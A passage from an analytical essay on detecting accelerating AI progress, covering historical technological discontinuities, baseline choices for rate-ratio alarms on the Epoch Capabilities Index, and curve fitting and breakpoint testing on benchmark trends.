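| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
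| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these leaps depend on a narrow measure. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A measure based on long documents would have shown no leap.

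Other jumps were large in years but may not have been surprising. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic, far above the speed of any aeroplane of the time. Grace notes that someone who followed rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds and rockets would eventually have the range. That observer would have recorded a lead of about 500 years but very few bits of surprise.

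AI Impacts' cutoffs are no use for recent AI because the field moves too fast, and a useful cutoff has to be in months. On the Epoch index, ten years of progress at 15 points a year is 150 points, four times the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. For a task length that doubles every four months, ten years is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined a secret project that spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI projects were then growing, even that project would have been slightly under four years ahead.

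### The land speed record

The land speed record shows how the choice of trend can create or remove a surprise. Wheel-driven cars held the record through 1963, and then jet-powered vehicles took over. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports that no vehicle was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through the whole history. When the baseline was instead several successive lines, each covering part of the history, four jet-powered vehicles were ahead by 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The researchers took the records from Wikipedia without checking them.

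Much of the difference comes from dividing the excess by the slope. Just before the second jet-powered record-holder appeared in 1964, the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year, so an excess of 18 mph was enough to reach the ten-year cutoff. If the average pace over the whole history had been, say, 6 mph a year, the same 18 mph would have equaled only three years of progress.

From then through 1965 the record rose by 164 mph a year, which makes the rate ratio about 90. Few changes of pace in AI are close to that size, yet on one reasonable baseline the years-ahead test detects no leap in the record. Grace explains that the jet-powered records came so close together that none was far from the average progress up to that time. She thinks the abrupt changes of pace are more basic than the leaps, which seems right. She also allows that short trends as well defined as these may deserve more weight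 than the study usually gives them. The first jet-powered record-holder was not ahead of the old trend and apparently not part of the faster one, so anyone who judged jets by it would have missed the faster progress that followed.

Leaps and changes of pace usually occur together. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in pace, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a leap. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds generally, a leap is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace. Some of the overlap is automatic, because a faster pace soon produces results ahead of the old trend.

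### Who chooses the curve

A sceptic could say that the AI Impacts researchers' choice of curves determined their results. The SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, grew more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a definite date. Against a hyperbolic trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead, and the warship data show no leaps of more than ten years.

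Grace's partial answer is that the hyperbola was due to reach infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was ahead of the curve by about the number of years left until then, so no ship of any size could have been much further ahead. A hyperbolic baseline for AI has the same limit. Shortly before the predicted date of infinite capability, even an enormous advance can be at most a few months early.

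Nuclear weapons show how much the choice between a straight line and an exponential can matter. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective. If the earlier progress is treated as exponential, it amounts to two doublings in a thousand years. The leap was about eleven more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at that rate, not far from AI Impacts' own figure. If the earlier progress is treated as a straight line, the leap equals about three million years of progress at the earlier rate.

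AI Impacts tried to limit the role of judgment with a few conventions. It treats every trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, leans towards exponential in doubtful cases, and doesn't assess a result unless there are at least two earlier ones to compare it with. When progress appears to have sped up, AI Impacts starts a new trend at the third point, so expectations rise after two leaps in a row rather than after one. This may be why the second telegraph cable counts as a leap of 1,335 years, although the first had already carried messages for about a month. Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three entries on the list of robust events.

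Her confidence seems justified for the biggest leaps, since nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead on either curve. It seems much less justified for leaps near the cutoff, such as the 12- and 13-year leaps in the land speed record. Surprises in AI usually amount to months of progress, so the choice of curve will matter more for them than it did for most of AI Impacts' ten events.

### Who chooses the cases

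AI Impacts found at least one large robust leap in 32% of its trends. Because the researchers had looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain them, AI Impacts offers its figures only as a loose upper bound on how often such leaps occur in similar trends.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid bias in the choice of cases by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about leaps. After reading mostly the Wikipedia entry for each, the post's author judged that 19 had seen a leap, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Of the 19, 12 had seen a big leap, which is 24% of the list. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, about 8% of technologies would have a large robust leap somewhere in their history. This method removes most of the selection bias but relies more on one person's judgment, and the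 author admits that an interest in leaps may have led to too many false positives.

One of AI Impacts' researchers replied that the two percentages describe different stages of a search. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that had a large robust leap, whereas the 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that look promising. The two lists shared eight technologies. If one doubtful case is left out, AI Impacts found large robust leaps in three of the other seven, or about 43%. Multiplying that by 24% gives roughly 10% of all technologies, close to the author's estimate, though seven cases are very few. The researcher also noted that some entries on the Wikipedia list, such as robotics, are whole fields, which have more chances to contain a leap than a single invention does. AI may be more like one of those fields.

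Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough archives, anyone can find a measure on which an upheaval looks gradual. The commenter preferred to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to react to it, such as the Aztecs when they encountered large ships. The author replied that the survey had not made sudden changes look gradual. Radar, for example, improved through several versions during the Second World War, but still counted as a leap because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. That answers the charge against the survey, but the commenter's question is still a good one. In terms of the four units, answering it means measuring surprisal under the Aztecs' forecast instead of years ahead of the trend in shipbuilding.

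The historical figures also help in calculating surprisal. On average, 1.4% of new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large robust leaps. Suppose a forecaster expects normal scatter around the line but adds a 1.4% chance of a leap that would put the index at least 6 points above the line. The probability of the result in the worked example then rises from 0.13% to about 1.5%, and the surprisal falls from 9.5 bits to 6. The 1.4% is probably too high, given how AI Impacts chose its trends, but even a tenth of that chance would double the probability and lower the surprisal by one bit.

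## Choosing the reference period, and when a lagging baseline hides progress

The lead in years and the rate ratio both compare recent progress with an earlier pace, so the analyst must choose which earlier years to use. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to 166 for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), or 14.9 points a year. The Astra score comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The table compares this pace with the pace in four possible reference periods. Two rows use only the models at either end of the period, with scores from Epoch AI's data of September 2026. The other two use the trends that Epoch AI fitted before and after April 2024, when a change of slope best matched its frontier records.

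| Reference period | Points a year | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.3 | 11 |
| Fitted trend, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fitted trend, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to o3, April 2024 to April 2025 | 19.1 | 0.78 |

With a cutoff ratio of 1.5, the same thirteen months trigger an alarm in the top two rows but count as ordinary, or even slightly slow, in the bottom two.

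The ratio of 11 is nearly meaningless. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-4 Turbo 127.6, a gain of only 1.4 points, while the 90% intervals for the two scores are 9.3 and 5.8 points wide. If the two errors were independent and roughly normal, the true change could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 7. The errors probably aren't independent, since many of the same benchmarks determine both scores, so the real range may be narrower. A gain of 7 would reduce the ratio to 2.3, a gain close to zero would make it extremely large, and a loss would make it negative. An analyst who mistakenly combined GPT-4's score of 125.8 from an earlier edition of the index with the current score for GPT-4 Turbo would get a ratio of 9. By contrast, a one-point error in Astra's score would change the ratio by only about 6%.

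The end points are also badly placed, because the reference period starts at a high with GPT-4 and ends at a low with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out that no model beat it on the index for almost a year. Epoch AI's straight line through the record scores of models without reasoning training rises by 6.4 points a year. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above that line and GPT-4 Turbo is 2.3 below it, so the score rose only 1.4 points from one to the other while the line rose 6.9. Starting one record earlier, with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, raises the pace to about 4 points a year and cuts the ratio to under 4, although Epoch AI advises caution with index values from before 2023.

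GPT-4 Turbo's low score has the opposite effect on the following year, making progress look faster. Of the 19.4 points between GPT-4 Turbo and o3, steady progress along Epoch AI's two trend lines accounts for 11. Another 4.7 points come from the one-off step up from the non-reasoning line to the reasoning line in September 2024. The remaining 3.7 arise because GPT-4 Turbo was below its line and o3 was above its own. Using that year as the reference period would mean expecting a similar jump every year. The reasoning-model trend rises by about 14.2 points a year. If that pace doubled, its ratio to the pace in the year before o3 would be 1.49, just below a cutoff of 1.5.

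An old, slow reference period exaggerates how surprising current progress is, and an unusually fast one understates it. A lagging baseline still reflects an earlier pace of progress, so after a speedup it usually overstates the surprise. It can also hide progress in less obvious ways. If the reference period moves forward with time, it gradually includes the acceleration, until the faster pace becomes the expected one. If the reference period is fixed, progress may stay above the cutoff permanently, and crossing the cutoff can then no longer signal a further speedup.

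### Fixed, expanding and trailing baselines

A fixed baseline always uses the same reference period. An expanding baseline starts from a fixed date and adds each new result. A trailing baseline uses a reference period of constant length that moves forward with time.

Suppose three analysts begin in September 2025 with the same reference period, March 2023 to March 2025, and compare it with the six months since. They repeat the exercise every half-year. The first analyst keeps the original two years, the second adds each new half-year to them, and the third always uses the two years that ended six months ago. These are the rate ratios they would have found from the record scores on the Epoch index:

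| Date | Points a year over the last six months | Fixed | Expanding | Trailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| March 2026 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| September 2026 | 14.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The pace of progress and its ratio to the fixed baseline ended almost exactly where they began. The ratio to the trailing baseline halved, and by September 2026 that baseline made AI progress look a little slow. Its reference period had dropped the slow months after GPT-4 and taken in the first reasoning models, which raised the expected pace from 8.2 to 16.0 points a year. With a cutoff of 1.5, an analyst would have reported an alarm three times using the fixed baseline, twice using the expanding baseline and once using the trailing baseline.

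The individual ratios are rough, because a half-year's gain depends on which record stood on the chosen days. In March 2025, the record was still o1's, set three months earlier. One remedy, which Epoch AI included among its robustness checks, is to join successive records with straight lines and read off a value for each day. This lowers the September 2025 ratio from 1.8 to 1.3, which removes the trailing baseline's only alarm. The gap between the baselines remains a year later, when the ratio is 1.5 with the fixed baseline and 0.85 with the trailing one.

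If the pace has never changed, the choice between the three matters much less, because all three analysts would expect roughly the same progress. The main argument for a long reference period would then be that more data make a steadier estimate. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where a single straight line fitted the results best. However, the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

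An alarm with a fixed baseline is even harder to clear if it tracks the level of capability instead of its pace. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Extended to that day, Epoch AI's reasoning-model trend stands at 168.2 and the older, non-reasoning trend at about 146.6. A model exactly on the newer trend would have been 22 points above the older one, or 3.4 years ahead of it. Even if the frontier had stayed at 166 from September 2026 onward, the older trend would not have caught up until late 2029, and the alarm would have continued until then.

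Under a rule about pace, the alarm ends when progress returns to its old pace. But with a fixed baseline, further acceleration triggers no new alarm. If the cutoff is 1.5 and the ratio is already 1.8, a rise to 3 changes only the number in the report.

### The gap

Expanding and trailing baselines need a further decision, because the reference period can run right up to the present or stop some time before it. If it runs up to the present, the test window counts on both sides of the comparison. With a six-month test window and a two-year reference period, a quarter of the baseline consists of the progress that the analyst is trying to judge. If the pace in the test window is *p* and the pace in the other 18 months was *q*, then

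$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{p}{\tfrac14 p+\tfrac34 q}$$

If the baseline is the average pace over the last two years, it includes the last six months that are being compared with it. When the pace has doubled in those six months, the ratio is therefore 1.6 instead of 2. The ratio can't exceed 4, even if there was no progress before them.

The reference period and the test window don't overlap if the gap between the end of the reference period and the present is at least as long as the test window. Some disease surveillance systems leave a gap for the same reason. The gap in the third row of the first table is too short, since Epoch AI's later trend runs to December 2025 and the thirteen months under test began that August. Part of the ratio of 0.96 therefore comes from comparing the same few months with themselves. The overlap makes little difference there because the pace hardly changed,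 but it would make a large difference during an acceleration.

Leaving a six-month gap before the present makes the baseline older and excludes the most useful data for predicting the next model's score. A gap makes sense only when the question is whether those six months were different from the baseline period.

### When the pace doubles once

Epoch AI's April 2024 date comes from a method that allows the pace of progress to change only once. It concedes that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods. We can work out how a threshold behaves under either a single change in pace or a continuous one if we treat progress as smooth instead of arriving in separate releases.

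The first case is a sudden change, where capability grows by 1 unit a year until a certain date and by 2 units a year from then on. The test window and the gap each last half a year, the trailing reference period lasts two years, and the cutoff ratio is 1.5. The time in years since the change is *t*.

During the first six months, the test window contains some of the old pace and some of the new. Its average pace is 1 + 2*t*. The whole reference period lies before the change, so the expected pace is 1 and

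$$\text{rate ratio} = 1+2t$$

This reaches 1.5 at *t* = 0.25, three months after the change, and 2 at six months, when the test window contains only the new pace.

After that, the faster progress begins to enter the reference period. A share of (*t* − 0.5)/2 of the reference period now lies after the change, which raises the expected pace to 1 + (*t* − 0.5)/2, so

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{2}{1+(t-0.5)/2}$$

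The ratio falls back to 1.5 when *t* is 1.17 years, or 14 months. The alarm then stops, although capability is still growing twice as fast as it did before the change. At 30 months, the whole reference period lies after the change, so the ratio is exactly 1.

With the same test window and cutoff, other baselines give alarms of very different lengths:

| Baseline | Alarm starts | Alarm stops |
|---|---|---|
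| Fixed, entirely before the change | 3 months | Never |
| Expanding from two years before the change, half-year gap | 3 months | 18 months |
| Expanding from two years before the change, no gap | 4 months | 12 months |
| Trailing two years, one-year gap | 3 months | 20 months |
| Trailing two years, half-year gap | 3 months | 14 months |
| Trailing two years, no gap | 5 months | 8 months |

The gap barely affects when the alarm starts but makes it last much longer, which matters if nobody is watching continuously. An organisation that checked the trailing baseline once a year, on a date unrelated to the change, would have about a 90% chance of catching the alarm with a half-year gap and about a 27% chance without one.

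More generally, suppose the pace is multiplied by *k*, the cutoff is *c*, the test window is *h*, the gap is *g* (at least as long as *h*) and the trailing reference period is *L*. If *k* is greater than *c*, then

$$t_{\text{start}} = \frac{h(c-1)}{k-1}, \qquad t_{\text{stop}} = g+\frac{L(k/c-1)}{k-1}$$

If *k* is smaller than *c*, the alarm never starts. Epoch AI's fitted pace rose by a factor of 1.85 in April 2024. With the same settings as before, a trailing baseline would have raised an alarm from late July 2024 to late April 2025, but not since. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1. At 1.3 the rule would have missed the change, and even at 3.1 the alarm would have ended by mid-October 2025.

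Whether this is a fault depends on what the alarm is for. An alarm that rings for eleven months and then resets suits someone who wants to hear about each change of pace when it happens. If the pace doubles again after the first doubling has passed out of the comparison, the trailing baseline will produce a second alarm, which a fixed baseline with a single cutoff won't. But someone who checks the rule after two and a half years to find out whether AI is moving faster than it used to will get the wrong answer.

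A one-off jump affects a trailing baseline for longer. In the earlier example, an index rises 15 points a year and then gains an extra 6 points at once, which gives a ratio of 1.8 for the first six months. The jump then enters the two-year reference period and raises the expected pace to 18 points a year, so ordinary progress gives a ratio of 0.83 for two years. If the pace really increased by half during that time, to 22.5 points a year, the ratio would not exceed 1.25. The 4.7-point step to reasoning models must have had a similar effect on any two-year baseline that included September 2024.

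### When the pace keeps rising

If AI systems contribute more and more to AI research, the pace might rise continuously instead of changing on one date. Let the pace at time *t* be *r*₀*e*^(*at*), which grows exponentially at rate *a*. The average pace in the test window is the total progress in it divided by its length:

$$\frac1h\int_{t-h}^{t} r_0e^{au}\,du = r_0e^{at}\,\frac{1-e^{-ah}}{ah}$$

The trailing reference period ends at *t* − *g* and has length *L*, so by the same calculation its average pace is

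$$\frac1L\int_{t-g-L}^{t-g} r_0e^{au}\,du = r_0e^{a(t-g)}\,\frac{1-e^{-aL}}{aL}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\text{rate ratio} = e^{ag}\cdot\frac{L\,(1-e^{-ah})}{h\,(1-e^{-aL})}$$

Because the time *t* cancels out, the ratio to a trailing baseline stays the same no matter how long the acceleration continues or how fast progress becomes.

Suppose the pace doubles every two years, so that *a* is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, and the test window is again half a year. The ratio then depends only on the length of the reference period and on the gap:

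| Reference period | No gap | Half-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| 2 years | 1.27 | 1.51 |
| 3 years | 1.48 | 1.76 |
| 4 years | 1.70 | 2.02 |

If the pace of progress doubles every two years, then with a half-year gap and a cutoff of 2, a two-year reference period will never produce an alarm and a four-year one always will. An analyst using either period will learn nothing from the rule, because its output never changes.

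The ratio is approximately the factor by which the pace grows between the middle of the reference period and the middle of the test window. With a half-year gap, these midpoints are 1.25 years apart for the two-year reference period and 2.25 years apart for the four-year one. A pace that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1.54 over the shorter interval and 2.18 over the longer. Both figures are slightly above the exact ratios. Requiring a pace of "twice the baseline" therefore means requiring the pace to double within roughly a certain number of months, which depends on the length of the reference period. For the two-year period, the pace has to double at least every 14 months to reach a ratio of 2.

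A trailing baseline can therefore still detect a change in the acceleration. If the pace had been doubling every two years and began to double every year, the two-year ratio would rise from 1.51 to 2.2 and cross the cutoff. That might be worth knowing, but most people who ask whether AI is speeding up have a different event in mind.

With an expanding baseline, the reference period keeps getting longer, so the ratio moves down the table's last column. The alarm begins when the reference period is about four years long because the period is then old enough on average, not because anything special happens to AI that year. With a fixed baseline, the ratio doubles every two years along with the pace, so it eventually crosses any cutoff and stays above it.

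Measuring task length in hours instead of doublings produces a permanent false alarm, and the formula also gives its size. When the index was launched, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so progress of 15 points a year is three doublings a year. The pace is constant on the index, and the ratio is 1 for every kind of baseline. In hours, the pace doubles every four months, and the ratio to a two-year trailing baseline with a half-year gap is always 7.4.

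The revenue of frontier AI companies is a real example of gradual acceleration. Todd's figures convert to 1.7 doublings a year in 2024, 2.2 in 2025 and 3.0 in early 2026. The early 2026 rate is 1.8 times the 2024 rate, 1.5 times the average for 2024 and 2025, and 1.3 times the 2025 rate. An analyst with a cutoff of 1.5 would get an alarm using a fixed 2024 baseline but not using a one-year trailing baseline.

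Todd's explanation is also a reason not to read too much into a ratio above the cutoff. OpenAI had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic by a factor of 10. Combined growth can accelerate even if neither company's growth rate rises, because Anthropic makes up a larger share of the total each year. If both kept to their own rates, combined growth would level off near a factor of 10 a year, or 3.3 doublings. For Todd, the open question is whether Anthropic can stay close to its old rate once it accounts for most of the revenue. The same arithmetic could apply to a capability index that combines several kinds of benchmark, if the kinds with faster gains were weighted more heavily over time.

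### Whether to re-base

Re-basing means replacing the reference period with a newer one. A trailing baseline does this continuously, while a fixed baseline changes only when someone decides to re-base it.

The case for re-basing is strongest in forecasting. After a lasting acceleration, the old reference period gives predictions that are consistently too low, and a forecaster who kept announcing surprises in the same direction would be ignoring the evidence. The oldest data are also usually the worst. GPT-4's 90% interval on the Epoch index is almost three times as wide as o3's, and many of today's benchmarks didn't exist when GPT-4 came out. A fixed baseline that progress has permanently exceeded is also of little use to evaluators who want a warning about the next model.

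The main argument against resetting the baseline every year is that small accelerations add up. If the pace of progress rises by 30% a year, each annual ratio is 1.3, so a cutoff of 1.5 never triggers an alarm, even though the pace after five years is 3.7 times what it was. Bengio and colleagues described how people who have adapted to each step may not notice how far they have come, and yearly resets can hide the total change in the same way.

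Discretion over the date is another problem, because an organisation could use it to trigger or avoid an alarm without falsifying any scores. An AI company that preferred not to have an alarm could reset its baseline just after an exceptionally good year and defend the decision by saying that newer data are more relevant. With the year before o3 as its new reference period, it would need progress of 28.7 points a year to reach a ratio of 1.5, compared with 12.5 if it used Epoch AI's trend from before April 2024. An organisation that wanted attention could instead choose the year after GPT-4, and would then have an alarm at 2 points a year, about a seventh of the recent trend.

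An automatic rule, such as AI Impacts' convention of starting a new trend at the third point, is harder to abuse, but two lucky results in a row could raise expectations for years. AISI took a simpler approach and compared its new cyber results with both the 8-month and the 4.7-month trend.

Keeping both baselines seems best in general, because the newer one is better for predicting the next result and the older one is better for measuring how much has changed. A fixed baseline with a single cutoff gives no further warning once that cutoff is passed, but setting several cutoffs in advance easily fixes this. Epoch AI's earlier trend was 8.3 points a year, so if the first cutoff is 1.5 times that rate and each later one is 1.5 times the one before, the cutoffs are 12.5, 18.8 and 28.1 points a year. The 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would have passed the first cutoff but stayed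 well short of the second, so further acceleration could still trigger a new warning.

Changes to the index sometimes force everyone who uses it to recalculate their baselines. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks would feed into the index. On 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch AI moved the whole index to a Bayesian model. It has also left open changing the two anchor scores. If it doubled the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 15 points a year would become 30 without any change in the models, so it treats only relative changes in slope as informative. A safety policy that specifies "12.5 points a year" could therefore become wrong when the index is rescaled. Specifying "1.5 times the pace from December 2021 to April 2024, with both paces taken from the same edition of the index" would avoid that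 problem, though a new edition could still alter the relative sizes of old and new gains.

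## Fitting the expected trend and testing for a change of pace

The reference period determines which results to include, but the analyst must still choose what type of curve to fit to them. Several types usually fit a few years of results about equally well, yet their forecasts can differ widely.

Suppose an index reads 100, 110 and 121 in years 0, 1 and 2. The best straight line predicts 131 for year 3. An exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, predicts 133, as does a hyperbola, which in this case reaches infinity in year 22. Ordinary scatter in the data would hide the difference. By year 10, the line predicts 205, the exponential 259 and the hyperbola 275, and by year 20 they predict 310, 673 and 2,200. The choice of curve therefore matters a great deal for a fixed baseline meant to last for years, though little for one that only has to predict the next few months.

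### A curve that levels off

Growth can also run into a ceiling. METR's original report described the length of task AI models can complete as growing exponentially, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, replied that METR's results fit a sigmoid at least as well. This S-shaped curve starts out almost exponential and then levels off:

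$$h(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *K* is its ceiling, *r* sets the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is halfway to its ceiling and yearly gains in hours start to shrink. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

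METR rejects logistic curves in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A logistic curve with current value *h* and ceiling *K* lies below its initial exponential by the fraction *h*/*K*, so a series that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% lower than it would be with no ceiling. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Time horizons therefore can't rule out a ceiling ten times the current record, but they can test a claim that the ceiling is close.

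The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the two curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in raw time, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of time. In raw time, a 14-minute error counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, although it is a tenth of GPT-5's time horizon, then put at 138 minutes, and nearly three times GPT-4's, which was about 5 minutes. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and the comparison used the same results as the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to make a rigorous forecast.

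Later results contradicted the sigmoid. The records on either side of its supposed inflection point were about an hour and a half, set by o3, and a little under two hours, set by Grok 4, which implies a ceiling between three and four hours. METR estimated 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even after a downward correction that March. The Opus 4.6 estimate depends heavily on a few tasks that METR has made public, but it is still over seven hours without them.

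Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model that is harder to refute. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential until the last one levels off. Until about July 2026, this model predicts nearly the same time horizons as METR's exponential, and both were too low for Opus 4.6. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.7 hours in November 2025 gives about 3.5 hours by February 2026, less than a third of Opus 4.6's result.

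There was no obvious plateau by November 2026 either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new METR evaluations of public models, which include much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on work that calls for judgment. A defender of the two-part model could say that a third technology had taken over from reasoning. That may be true, but a theory that allows a new sigmoid whenever growth continues provides little basis for setting a threshold.

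### Testing curves on results they haven't seen

A better way to choose a curve is to backtest it, which means fitting it to the earlier results only and checking its predictions against the later ones. Ge and colleagues thought they had too few results to hold any back. Epoch AI tried it in April 2026 with eight curves:

- a single straight line
- a straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, which need not meet or share a slope
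- a line that may bend once
- three curves that accelerate fairly gently (a straight line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic and a power law)
- an exponential
- a hyperbola.

Epoch AI applied the curves to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index made from WeirdML. The procedure works like an expanding baseline. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and used them to predict all later results. It then added one result at a time, refitting the curves each time, until it had used all the data. It ranked the curves by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff. It chose that period in advance so that it couldn't pick one that favoured a particular curve.

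Three of the four measures showed acceleration compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The pair of lines fit those three best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a slope two to three times as steep. Epoch AI tested this ranking by leaving out single results or short stretches of data and checking whether another curve would then fit best. Several other accelerating curves remained plausible, so the study supports a speedup but not a precise growth rate.

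On WeirdML, a single line did best. The shortage of early data may explain this, but Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions may also play a part. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by trial and error, so the speedup may be smaller in other areas.

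One weakness of the study is that the people who chose the curves had seen the later results, even though the backtest left those results out when fitting the curves. Nobody working in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because there weren't any. The two lines therefore succeed partly because of hindsight, and a forecaster who uses them also has to guess when the next new kind of model will arrive. The gently accelerating curves need less hindsight, so their good performance is arguably stronger evidence that progress sped up.

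### The bend in April 2024

The date of April 2024 comes from an earlier study, in which Epoch AI compared a single straight line with a line that bends once. It used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 were frontier records. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, leaving out the first and last tenth of the range. For each date, it found the two slopes that minimized the sum of squared residuals, requiring the lines to meet at the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

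A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as one that can't, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch AI used two standard scores for this, and lower is better on both:

$$\text{AIC}=n\ln\frac{RSS}{n}+2k,\qquad \text{BIC}=n\ln\frac{RSS}{n}+k\ln n$$

*RSS* is the sum of squared residuals, *n* is the number of results and *k* is the number of parameters, which is two for the straight line and four for the bent one. Adding the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend. This is decent but not strong evidence. With only 17 results, the usual small-sample correction to AIC would reduce the odds from 13.5 to 1 to 4 to 1 or lower.

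Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, with replacement, and fitted both lines to each. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of samples and the better BIC in about 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models. However, this test doesn't measure how often a perfectly steady trend would appear to bend, because every sample came from data that already contained whatever bend there was.

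The date is much less certain than the speedup. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a smaller speedup, of 40%, in October 2024.

### A step or a steeper slope

The April 2024 bend is hard to attribute to reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, that September. The fit requires the two lines to meet, which may explain the discrepancy. This constraint rules out a sudden step, so any step in the data has to appear as an earlier bend or a steeper slope.

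In Epoch AI's separate fits to the more recent data, the reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and the other line by 6.4. The reasoning line was 4.7 points higher in September 2024, so if extended backwards it would have met the other line 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A sudden step followed by faster growth can therefore look like a bend about seven months before the step.

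The opposite mistake is just as easy to make soon after a change. If reasoning models had brought only the step, with no change in slope, the index six months later would have been 3.9 points lower than if the slope had also risen. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, o1's 90% interval was also 3.9 points wide, so an analyst in March 2025 could hardly have distinguished the two cases. By September 2026 the difference was 15.6 points, and a step alone could no longer explain the scores.

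After a one-time jump in capability, the analyst should raise the baseline trend line but keep its slope, whereas after an acceleration the old slope no longer applies.

### Paying for the search

An analyst who searches a chart for a bend will usually find one. If the analyst tested ten independent dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Neighbouring dates on a chart are far from independent, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

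The economist Gregory Chow described the standard test for a change on a date fixed in advance in 1960. It compares the squared error of a model without a break with that of a model that has one:

$$F=\frac{(RSS_{\text{no break}}-RSS_{\text{break}})/q}{RSS_{\text{break}}/(n-k)}$$

Here *q* is the number of parameters that the break adds, and *k* is the total number in the model with the break. A large *F* means that the break reduces the error more than chance normally would. The test is valid if the date was chosen without reference to the results, such as the day a law came into force. If someone chose the date because the chart bends there, the test will find a significant break too often.

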